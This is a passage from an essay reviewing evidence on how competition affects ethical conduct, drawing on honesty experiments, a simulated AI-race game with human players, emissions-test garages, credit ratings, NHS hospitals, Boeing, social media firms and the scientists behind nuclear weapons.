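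A smaller experiment supports Isler's suggestion. In *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* (2023), losers overstated their results in an idiom task by 1.95 on average and winners by 0.97. The gap was wider among people who competed alone than among teams, but that difference could be due to chance. If losing makes people less honest, winner-take-all contests should reduce honesty more than ordinary markets do, because they produce more losers.

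### Competing against a rival

Most of these participants competed against strangers. In *Whatever it takes*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) studied competition with a rival, meaning a particular opponent whom someone especially wants to beat because of their history together. Two shops can compete for the same customers without being rivals in this sense. Retired tennis players may still feel this rivalry when they meet in a charity match.

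| People studied | Measure | Against a rival | Against another competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in 2,788 Italian football matches | Yellow cards per match | 6.03 | 4.25 |
| 65 American students | Lied for money | 50% | 12% |
| 88 online workers | Deceived the other side in a negotiation | 56% | 33% |
| 160 online workers | Wrote a deceptive opening offer for an imagined negotiation | 47% | 25% |

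The football rivals were teams from the same city. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for attendance, league positions and how readily the referee gave cards, but referees may also be stricter in local derbies. The students attended Ohio State University and believed they were playing against someone from the University of Michigan, its old rival, or from one of two other universities. By lying they could hope to earn 80 cents instead of 40. Twelve of the 24 students facing a rival lied, compared with five of the other 41. With so few people, the true difference could be much smaller.

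In the 88-person experiment, workers played car dealers who were selling equipment and could exaggerate an offer they had already received. Some read that they had competed closely with the buyer for about 20 years. These workers were barely more likely than the others to state a false figure (28% against 24%), but much more likely to mislead the buyer in vaguer ways, such as calling a modest offer "very generous" (28% against 8%). This resembles the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick describe, since a vague exaggeration is easier to excuse than a false number. However, these workers also read in their instructions that they felt rivalry towards the buyer, so some may have been playing the part.

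In the last experiment, 19% of people who imagined negotiating with an acquaintance wrote something deceptive. That is not clearly different from the 25% for an ordinary competitor, and it fits the small average effect that Huber and colleagues found. People who had a rival in mind said their self-respect and status depended more on beating that person. They also agreed more strongly that winning mattered more to them than how they won. This is some of the most direct evidence from these experiments that rivalry can change what people want. But the negotiation was imaginary, and people chose which rival to think about.

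In earlier research, Kilduff and colleagues found that rivalry grows between opponents who are similar, are evenly matched and meet often. Hirschman thought repeated dealings soften buyers, sellers and business partners, but repeated contests with the same competitor may have the opposite effect. The leading AI companies resemble one another and compete repeatedly for the same customers and staff, so they seem likely to develop this kind of rivalry. Kilduff and colleagues did not test whether their results apply to companies, and they note that firms that meet in several markets sometimes hold back for fear of retaliation.

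### Tournament pay and moral judgement

Chen (2016), in *Markets, Morality, and Economic Growth*, tested whether competitive pay changes moral attitudes. He hired online workers, mostly American and Indian, to copy paragraphs of *The Wealth of Nations* in Tagalog, a language they did not know. Everyone earned 10 cents a paragraph for the first three. Chen then kept half the workers at that rate and put the rest in groups of three, where the most accurate worker earned 30 cents a paragraph and the others earned nothing, so average pay was the same. In total, 180 people finished.

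Chen then asked some workers whether it was permissible to divert a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a track where it would kill one, and 83% in each pay condition said yes. Other workers had to say whether it was permissible to save the five by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. This time, 47% of those on ordinary pay said yes, compared with 14% of those who had competed.

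Whether the competitors became more moral depends on one's view of morality. They did if it is always wrong to use a person in this way, but they became less moral if judged by the number of lives saved. Competitors were also less likely to give 10 cents of their earnings to charity (41% against 51%), although a gap of that size among 180 people could easily be due to chance. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could have reached opposite conclusions about the same contest, which may help explain why the 45 designs disagreed.

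In other studies, about 30% of people approve of pushing the man, which is between the figures for Chen's two groups. So competition may have made workers less willing to approve, or ordinary pay may have made them more willing. Chen also found signs that the effect reversed in richer countries, and suggests that people react differently to competition when it is familiar and seems fair. This is only a possibility, because the study had so few workers from each country.

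### A simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race like those in the theoretical models. They paired online participants and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned slightly more. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won £2, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the number of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

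These rules imply the following average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race.

| What the players do | Each earns, with a maximum risk of 10% | Each earns, with a maximum risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| One chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | £2.18 and £0.17 | £1.99 and £0.17 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | £1.22 | £0.14 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, both players do well if they stay safe, but either can do better by choosing Unsafe once more than the other. If both keep trying to do that, they end up with almost nothing.

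Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose it less often at 90%. They had also expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict their choices, but it did not. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants they analysed, and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one analysis, the odds were more than twice as high. This may be partly because some pairs were more inclined to take risks from the start. When the researchers used the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for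 statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this difference was statistically significant in only some analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe again.

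The players also responded surprisingly little to the risk. Always choosing Unsafe did no harm when the maximum risk was 10%, even if both players did it, but was ruinous when the maximum was 90%. Yet the share of Unsafe choices differed by only eight percentage points between the two conditions. All the players had passed a comprehension test, but some may still have misjudged the odds or chosen almost at random.

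The experiment cannot show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. It also doesn't directly test morals, because players who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings.

### From online workers to executives

If competition by itself quickly made most people much less honest or generous towards strangers, the 45 experiments would probably have shown it. They are less useful for predicting how executives will behave. Participants spent at most 15 minutes on the task and typically earned less than £3. Executives may gain millions by misleading customers, but they can also lose their careers or go to prison. Higher stakes could therefore make executives behave better or worse than the participants did.

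Executives also rarely act alone. Colleagues can object, lawyers can block a decision, and a board can demand that it go ahead. Someone who wouldn't lie for 40 cents may approve a misleading report that several departments have already signed. Behavior also varies between professional settings, and the coin-tossing experiments with real bankers gave different results at different banks.

The experiments are also brief. A participant soon forgets an anonymous opponent, while a chief executive may spend a decade trying to beat the same company. The experiments on personal rivalry come closer to the executive's situation, but they relied on rivalries that participants already had or had to imagine. None followed the same people for years to see whether competition had changed what they wanted.

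Finally, experimenters randomly assign people to compete so that those who compete are no different from those who don't. But chief executives have usually won a long series of promotions, and may have wanted to win more than most people do from the start. Because random assignment removes this kind of difference, these experiments cannot test whether competition brings less scrupulous people to power.

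## What has competition done to conduct outside the laboratory?

Studies of real industries follow people whose livelihoods are at stake, often for years. But firms aren't randomly assigned to face competition, so researchers need other ways to show that it changed conduct. The results are mixed. Competition made New York garages more lenient towards polluting cars and may have made credit ratings less accurate. In English hospitals, it seems to have saved some patients and harmed others.

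### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State relies on private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied it), so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver doesn't return, the garage can also lose service and repair work, which can bring in more than $2,000 a year for a single car.

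The study covered 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, roughly one in every hundred failing cars would have passed if the station had one more rival nearby. The first rival raised the pass rate by about three times as much.

Cars in areas with many garages might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases where competition should make little or no difference. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates were no higher when more garages were nearby, and if anything were lower. Nearby rivals also made no clear difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

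A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The state allowed two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each nearby rival garage raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer ones. This pattern is hard to explain unless garages were cheating to keep customers.

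Each additional rival nearby raised new garages' pass rate about four times as much as it raised that of established garages, although new garages with no rival nearby passed slightly fewer cars than established ones. New garages had few loyal customers and could not offer an introductory discount, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year.

The inspectors' own values seem to have mattered little. They earned hourly wages, and earlier research by two of the same economists had found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. An inspector who becomes more lenient at a new garage has changed his conduct and could presumably change it back.

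Competition from nearby garages probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. A garage has some reason to please its customers even without a rival close by. Studies of an older kind of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

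### Ratings paid for by the company being rated

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it free of charge. Investors want accurate ratings, but borrowers want high ones so they can borrow more cheaply. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, began to grow in the 1990s. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

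*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. As Fitch's share increased, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting both default and the interest rates that investors demanded. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

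One possible reason is that Fitch reduced the profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation. It can take years to find out whether a rating was accurate, so an agency that gives honest ratings loses business now in return for trust later. If a competitor will take much of the later business anyway, the sacrifice is less worthwhile. A lost reputation plays the same part as the fine in Thanassoulis's model.

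Cause and effect could run the other way if Fitch found it easier to grow in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked whether companies' accounts also predicted default less well in the industries where Fitch grew, and found that they did not. The two researchers also used Fitch's 1995 share of each industry to predict later competition there, since Fitch tended to grow faster where it had started small. Events of the 2000s could not have influenced the 1995 shares.

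Even so, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens the claim that competition inflated ratings, although ratings can become less informative without becoming higher. The evidence on ratings of governments is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings to win business.

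The agencies knew about the problem. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise accurate ratings, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since borrowers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Moody's would have benefited from having fewer competitors, so he had an interest in believing this.

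### Hospitals that compete for patients

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried two kinds of competition between hospitals. During the 1990s, public hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, which could bargain over price but knew little about the quality of care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that this competition was associated with higher death rates from heart attacks but shorter waiting times. The authorities could judge waiting times much more easily than how well a hospital kept patients alive, so hospitals had reason to put money and effort into shortening waits rather than improving survival.

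In 2006 the government introduced a different kind of competition. It gave patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment and, over the next two years, more information about them, and it paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with those that had few, before and after the change. Heart attack patients had been more likely to die where hospitals were close together, but by 2007 they were less likely to. A 10% increase in the concentration of the local market, meaning that fewer hospitals treated more of the patients, raised the death rate by about 2.5%, which would take the average rate from 13.2% to 13.5%.

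Quality can itself affect measures of competition, because an excellent hospital draws patients away from its neighbours and makes the market look more concentrated. Gaynor and colleagues therefore measured concentration using predictions of where patients would go, based on facts such as distance but not on quality. They also found no sign that competition had achieved its results by raising spending. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes the final version of the study, in which heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

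*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after 2006. In 2015, Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen used a different method to test whether competition was the cause. British governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they might lose the next election, so these areas keep more hospitals for reasons that have little to do with hospital quality. Using only this variation, Bloom and his colleagues estimated that one additional rival cut heart attack deaths by 9.7% and improved hospital management.

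The case for competition looks weaker with more data. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) covers nine years of emergency patients, including 288,279 with heart attacks, and accounts for different types of heart attack. It finds no statistically significant effect of the 2006 reform on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. The death rate after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5%, but the true effect could be close to zero.

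Patients can choose their hospital for a planned operation, but not for a heart attack or a broken hip. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) found that competition had made some planned operations worse. After the reform, emergency readmissions following a hip replacement rose by 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none. The rate before the reform was 5.72%. Readmissions after knee replacements also rose, while heart bypass operations showed no effect.

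These results are surprising, because other research had found that patients avoided hospitals with high readmission rates after hip replacements. The economists' likely explanation is that hospitals lost money on hip and knee replacements because the fixed price did not cover the cost, so each patient a hospital attracted through better care made its finances worse. Surgeons may also have shifted their effort from planned operations to emergencies in the same department, which would help explain why fewer people died of hip fractures. Although these hospitals had no owners to take profits, they seem to have responded to financial incentives, like the Californian non-profits that Duggan studied.

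### What customers want and what they can see

| Market | What the customer wants | Can the customer see it? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | A pass | Yes | More polluting cars pass |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Yes | Less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Cheap, quick and effective care | Price and waiting times, but hardly survival | Shorter waits, more heart attack deaths |
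| English hospitals after 2006, heart attacks | Effective care | Partly | Fewer deaths in three studies, no clear effect in a fourth |
| English hospitals after 2006, hips and knees | Effective care | Partly | More emergency readmissions |

Competition pushes firms to give customers more of what they want and can see. Drivers want to pass emissions tests and borrowers want high credit ratings, and both can tell at once whether they got what they wanted. The people who would suffer, such as those who breathe the fumes, don't choose the garage. Patients want to survive, so competition among hospitals can improve care if patients or their doctors have some idea which hospitals are good.

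The New York garages and the English hospitals after 2006 both faced fixed prices, and the results for the garages and for heart attack patients mostly fit Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction for such markets. The results for hip and knee operations add the condition that the seller must gain from having another customer.

None of these studies measured what managers or staff wanted for its own sake. The closest evidence comes from interviews for an official evaluation of the English reforms, in which hospital employees said they wanted their hospital to be known as the best place for particular procedures. If rivalry strengthened that wish, it made employees keener to beat other hospitals in a way that helps patients.

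### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus A320neo among the causes.

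Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing was leaning towards designing a new aeroplane until American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets in July 2011. Within weeks, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The larger engines affected how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS. Competition with Airbus therefore influenced which plane Boeing built and how quickly it had to build it.

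Competition also affected what Boeing promised customers. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if regulators required such training. Boeing employees noted in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and the company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airlines also wanted safe planes, but when they placed their orders they could see the price and the cost of training, and most did not know that MCAS existed.

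Some of the decisions criticised in the investigation would have saved Boeing money even if Airbus had not existed. Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a system that could have detected bad sensor readings, citing its cost and the possible need for training. Even a monopolist could have charged airlines more for a plane that needed no extra training. In 2017 Boeing learned that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes, and planned to wait until a 2020 software update to fix it. By 2018 Boeing had orders for more than 4,000 737s, so it was rushing to increase production as much to deliver planes and collect payment as to win new customers from Airbus.

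Boeing also did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this work reported potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. An employer benefits from a favourable inspection even without a rival, so this pressure may not have come from competition.

Many employees evidently still cared about safety. Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, wrote to its head in June 2018 that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aeroplane, and recommended stopping production. Production continued. The investigation supports the view that competition changed the company's conduct but left many people's values intact. It does not show how Boeing would have behaved without Airbus, and Airbus faced the same rivalry without producing a similar disaster.

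### Social media and time spent

Social media companies earn money mostly from advertising, so they profit when people spend longer on their apps. Users choose to open the apps, but many would like to use them less. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use among the Americans they studied. A feed that is hard to put down therefore gives people what they choose in the moment, which may differ from what they would have chosen beforehand.

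Some of the best evidence comes from an American antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for monopolising social networking. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the commission in November 2025, partly because TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta for users' time. Meta had responded to TikTok's growth by filling its own apps with short videos that software selects for each user. By then, Americans were looking at friends' posts for only 17% of the time they spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Competition thus changed what the products were for, although Meta had a legal interest in showing that the competition was fierce.

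Other court documents describe decisions that can be explained without competition. TikTok makes money from each extra minute of use, whether a teenager would otherwise have spent it on Instagram or asleep. Fourteen American attorneys general sued the company in October 2024, and journalists were able to read passages that Kentucky had tried to black out of its complaint. The passages described a tool that reminded teenagers to stop after an hour. In tests, it reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage.

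A court filing by people suing Meta, unsealed in November 2025, alleges that the company's growth staff estimated that Instagram would lose about 1.5 million active teenage users a year if it made all teenagers' accounts private by default. The change would have protected teenagers from strangers, but Meta did not make it for all of them until 2024. Even a company with no rivals would dislike losing that many users, though the fear of losing them to another app could have made the decision harder. Meta says that the plaintiffs quoted its documents selectively, and lawyers on both sides choose documents to win cases.

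The first of these cases to reach a jury was tried in Los Angeles. Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff in January 2026, just before the trial, and in March the jury found the remaining defendants, Meta and YouTube, negligent. Neither outcome shows whether competition affected the companies' conduct. The settlements were confidential, and the jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless, which they could have been with or without competitors.

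### Change over generations

Markets may affect people's values too slowly to notice within one company or industry. Shleifer expects markets to improve ethical conduct in the long run by making societies richer. Other researchers have asked whether trading itself teaches people to treat strangers fairly, as Montesquieu believed.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in 2010 in 15 societies, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage-earners. Participants received a sum of money and could share it with an anonymous person from their own community. Across the societies, people offered more where households bought a larger share of their food. The Hadza, Tanzanian foragers who bought almost none of their food, gave 26% on average, while people in a Missouri town, who bought all of theirs, gave 47%. Followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also tended to offer more.

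Fairness may lead to trading, rather than the reverse, if fair-minded people do better in trade. Henrich and colleagues reduced this problem by using the average share of food that each community bought, so that differences between neighbours could not produce the result. They also controlled for income, wealth and education. But a whole community with a reputation for fairness might attract more traders, and they cannot rule that out with their data.

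In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), Benjamin Enke analysed the folklore of a much larger set of societies, 943 pre-industrial groups. He found that groups with money and trade between communities told more stories about helping others, trust, and moral rules that apply to everyone. Their folklore also referred more often to guilt, shame and anger at wrongdoing.

To address reverse causation, Enke compared neighbouring groups, which shared much of their environment and history. He also used two geographic features that encourage trade but could not have been created by a group's morals. These were closeness to historical trade routes and the variety of natural environments nearby, which gives people different goods to exchange. He calls this evidence of a causal effect tentative. A trade route also brings missionaries, migrants and foreign stories, any of which could change a group's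 folklore without anyone becoming used to bargaining. People may also tell stories about honesty because they find it hard to practise.

Both studies measure trade, which can happen without much competition between sellers. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele studied competition itself in *The origins of human prosociality* (2018). They reasoned that a firm whose employees leave the work to one another will probably fail if it has serious rivals, but can survive if it doesn't. Competition should therefore favour firms with cooperative staff, and people who work in them should learn to expect cooperation. In surveys, Americans in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted.

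Trusting people might choose competitive industries, so the economists looked for changes that workers had not chosen. American states relaxed their banking laws at different times from the 1970s onwards, which made it easier to start firms and increased competition. Trust rose in the states that did this. In Germany, surveys of the same people year after year showed that individuals became more trusting after they moved to a more competitive industry. This rules out the possibility that the movers had always been more trusting, but something else in their lives could have caused both the move and the rise in trust.

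Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in France in which they randomly assigned some participants to compete. Participants could contribute money to a group, and in some sessions a group's earnings depended on contributing more than another group. Those who competed contributed more and afterwards expressed more trust in other people. Random assignment rules out reverse causation, and no group had time to fail and disappear, so the participants must have learned from the contest itself.

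This seems to conflict with the 45 online experiments in which competition slightly worsened behaviour. But in most of those, individuals competed against one another, while the French participants needed their own group's help to win. Competition between firms may make colleagues more cooperative and still lead them to mistreat outsiders. For example, the staff of a New York garage could trust one another completely while passing cars that should have failed.

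## What did the nuclear arms race do to the people who built the weapons?

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons wrote down their reasons in letters, official reports and memoirs, which garage owners and hospital managers rarely do. The letters and reports are better evidence than the memoirs, because most of the memoirists wrote decades later, when they knew how things had turned out.

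The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard left Germany after Hitler took power in 1933. When chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he began to fear a German atomic bomb, and in August 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about it. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, persuaded himself that the only way to stop Germany using such a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes a passage in which he wrote that he never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, New Mexico, to work at the main laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb.

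### When the rival dropped out

In 1942, German officials concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and continued only a small research effort. The Allies learned this only in November 1944, when American investigators captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, agreed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* that the Germans never matched even the first American reactor, which ran in December 1942.

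Rotblat already had doubts. In *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he thought the Germans were unlikely to build the bomb first if it was taking the Americans so long, though he worried that they might find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had given up on the bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. Security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so few of them could have followed his example.

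Groves's testimony supports Rotblat's memory of the dinner. Groves told a hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge in 1942. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. So almost from the start, those in charge had a wider purpose than the one Rotblat had joined for, and some of the scientists who joined out of fear of Germany might not have worked for it.

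Rotblat asked other scientists, then and later, why they had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He gave no numbers, and his account dates from 1985.

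Richard Feynman, who worked under Bethe, gave a different explanation. He said in 1981 that he had joined because of the German threat but had not reconsidered when Germany lost: "I simply didn't think." His colleague Robert Wilson likewise said he could not understand why he had not walked away, given everything he believed. They had stopped checking whether their work still served the reason they had given for it, and neither described coming to want something new. This resembles the ethical fading that Tenbrunsel and Messick describe.

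Germany's defeat came close to testing whether people return to their old conduct when a rivalry ends, and at first they did not. Many at Los Alamos may not have known in late 1944 that the German project had failed, but all of them knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and hardly anyone left. However, the war with Japan was still going on. After it ended, the theoretical division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946, according to Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. Bethe wrote that the scientists felt they had done their duty, like the soldiers, and deserved to return to research and teaching. The war seems to have changed what most of them did for a few years but left their ambitions largely the same.

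### Objections from Chicago

Most of the scientists who objected in 1945 worked at the project's laboratory in Chicago. It had finished its main task, which was to build a working reactor and develop a method of making plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the Chicago staff had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues elsewhere. Since the same project had hired the scientists at both Chicago and Los Alamos for the same war, deadline pressure may explain much of the silence at Los Alamos.

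On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven in Chicago, including Szilard and chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government a report advising against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that this would start an unlimited arms race and ruin the chances of an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, passed the report on with a note saying that it overlooked the lives the bomb might save. On 16 June, a panel of four senior scientists (Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and the director of Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer) told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

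Szilard then wrote a petition. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) explained that the signatories had until recently feared an atomic attack that only the same weapon could deter, but with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), sent to colleagues at other sites, pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, though protest had been far more dangerous for them than it would be for the scientists. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard) reports that 59 people in Chicago signed the first version, which asked the President to rule out using the bomb in the current phase of the war. Szilard softened it to win more support. He and 69 others signed the final version, dated 17 July, which asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had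 seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Groves held the petition back until 1 August, and it never reached President Truman.

A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July found wider unease than the number of signatures suggests. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 72% preferred a demonstration, followed by a new chance for Japan to surrender, and the remaining 13% opposed any military use. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could have meant an attack on a city.

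Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the race to build the bomb, and he tried to limit the consequences as soon as Germany, the rival he feared, was no longer a threat. His case supports the claim that competition changes what people do without changing what they value. But his values had little effect on the outcome, because by 1945 the decision to use the bomb belonged to people who had never shared his reason for building it.

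### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, called for an all-out effort to build one. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its power is limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October.

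The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted attempt to build a hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote that the bomb should never be built and warned that it could become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from trying to build their own, and that if the Soviets succeeded, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. They also thought that by refusing to build it, the United States could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

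Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because any country developing the weapon would have to test it, and others would probably detect the test.

These advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb but not the arms race as a whole. In the same report, they called for urgent studies of how to make more material for atomic bombs, and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They opposed the hydrogen bomb just after the rival had done something alarming, so rivalry had plainly not removed their objection to mass killing. But they also believed that refusing to build it would do the country little harm. Like the baker who would give up a tenth of her profit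 but not half, they might have decided differently if they had thought the country needed it to survive.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the Soviets would not hesitate to develop the weapon and might take American restraint for weakness, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Senator Brien McMahon also pressed for a crash programme, and History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports Truman's complaint that the military was blitzing him into it. On 31 January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that work on it would continue, but in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to the New York Review of Books.

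In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was likely to work, and the advisory committee quickly supported it. Oppenheimer told his 1954 hearing that the committee would never have opposed this design if it had been proposed in 1949, which is hard to reconcile with the moral language of the original report. He also said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, then argue about what to do with it afterwards. Rotblat described the same curiosity, which can drive scientists even when they have no rival. Bethe, by contrast, concluded that the Soviets could presumably find the new design too.

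The dispute also changed who had influence. Oppenheimer and Conant left the advisory committee when their terms ended in 1952, and that year the government opened a second weapons laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for, at Livermore, California. In 1953 Lewis Strauss, an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. People who wanted to build faster gained power at the expense of those who had urged restraint, as the selection claim predicts. But anti-communism and personal enmity also contributed, and both are hard to separate from the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

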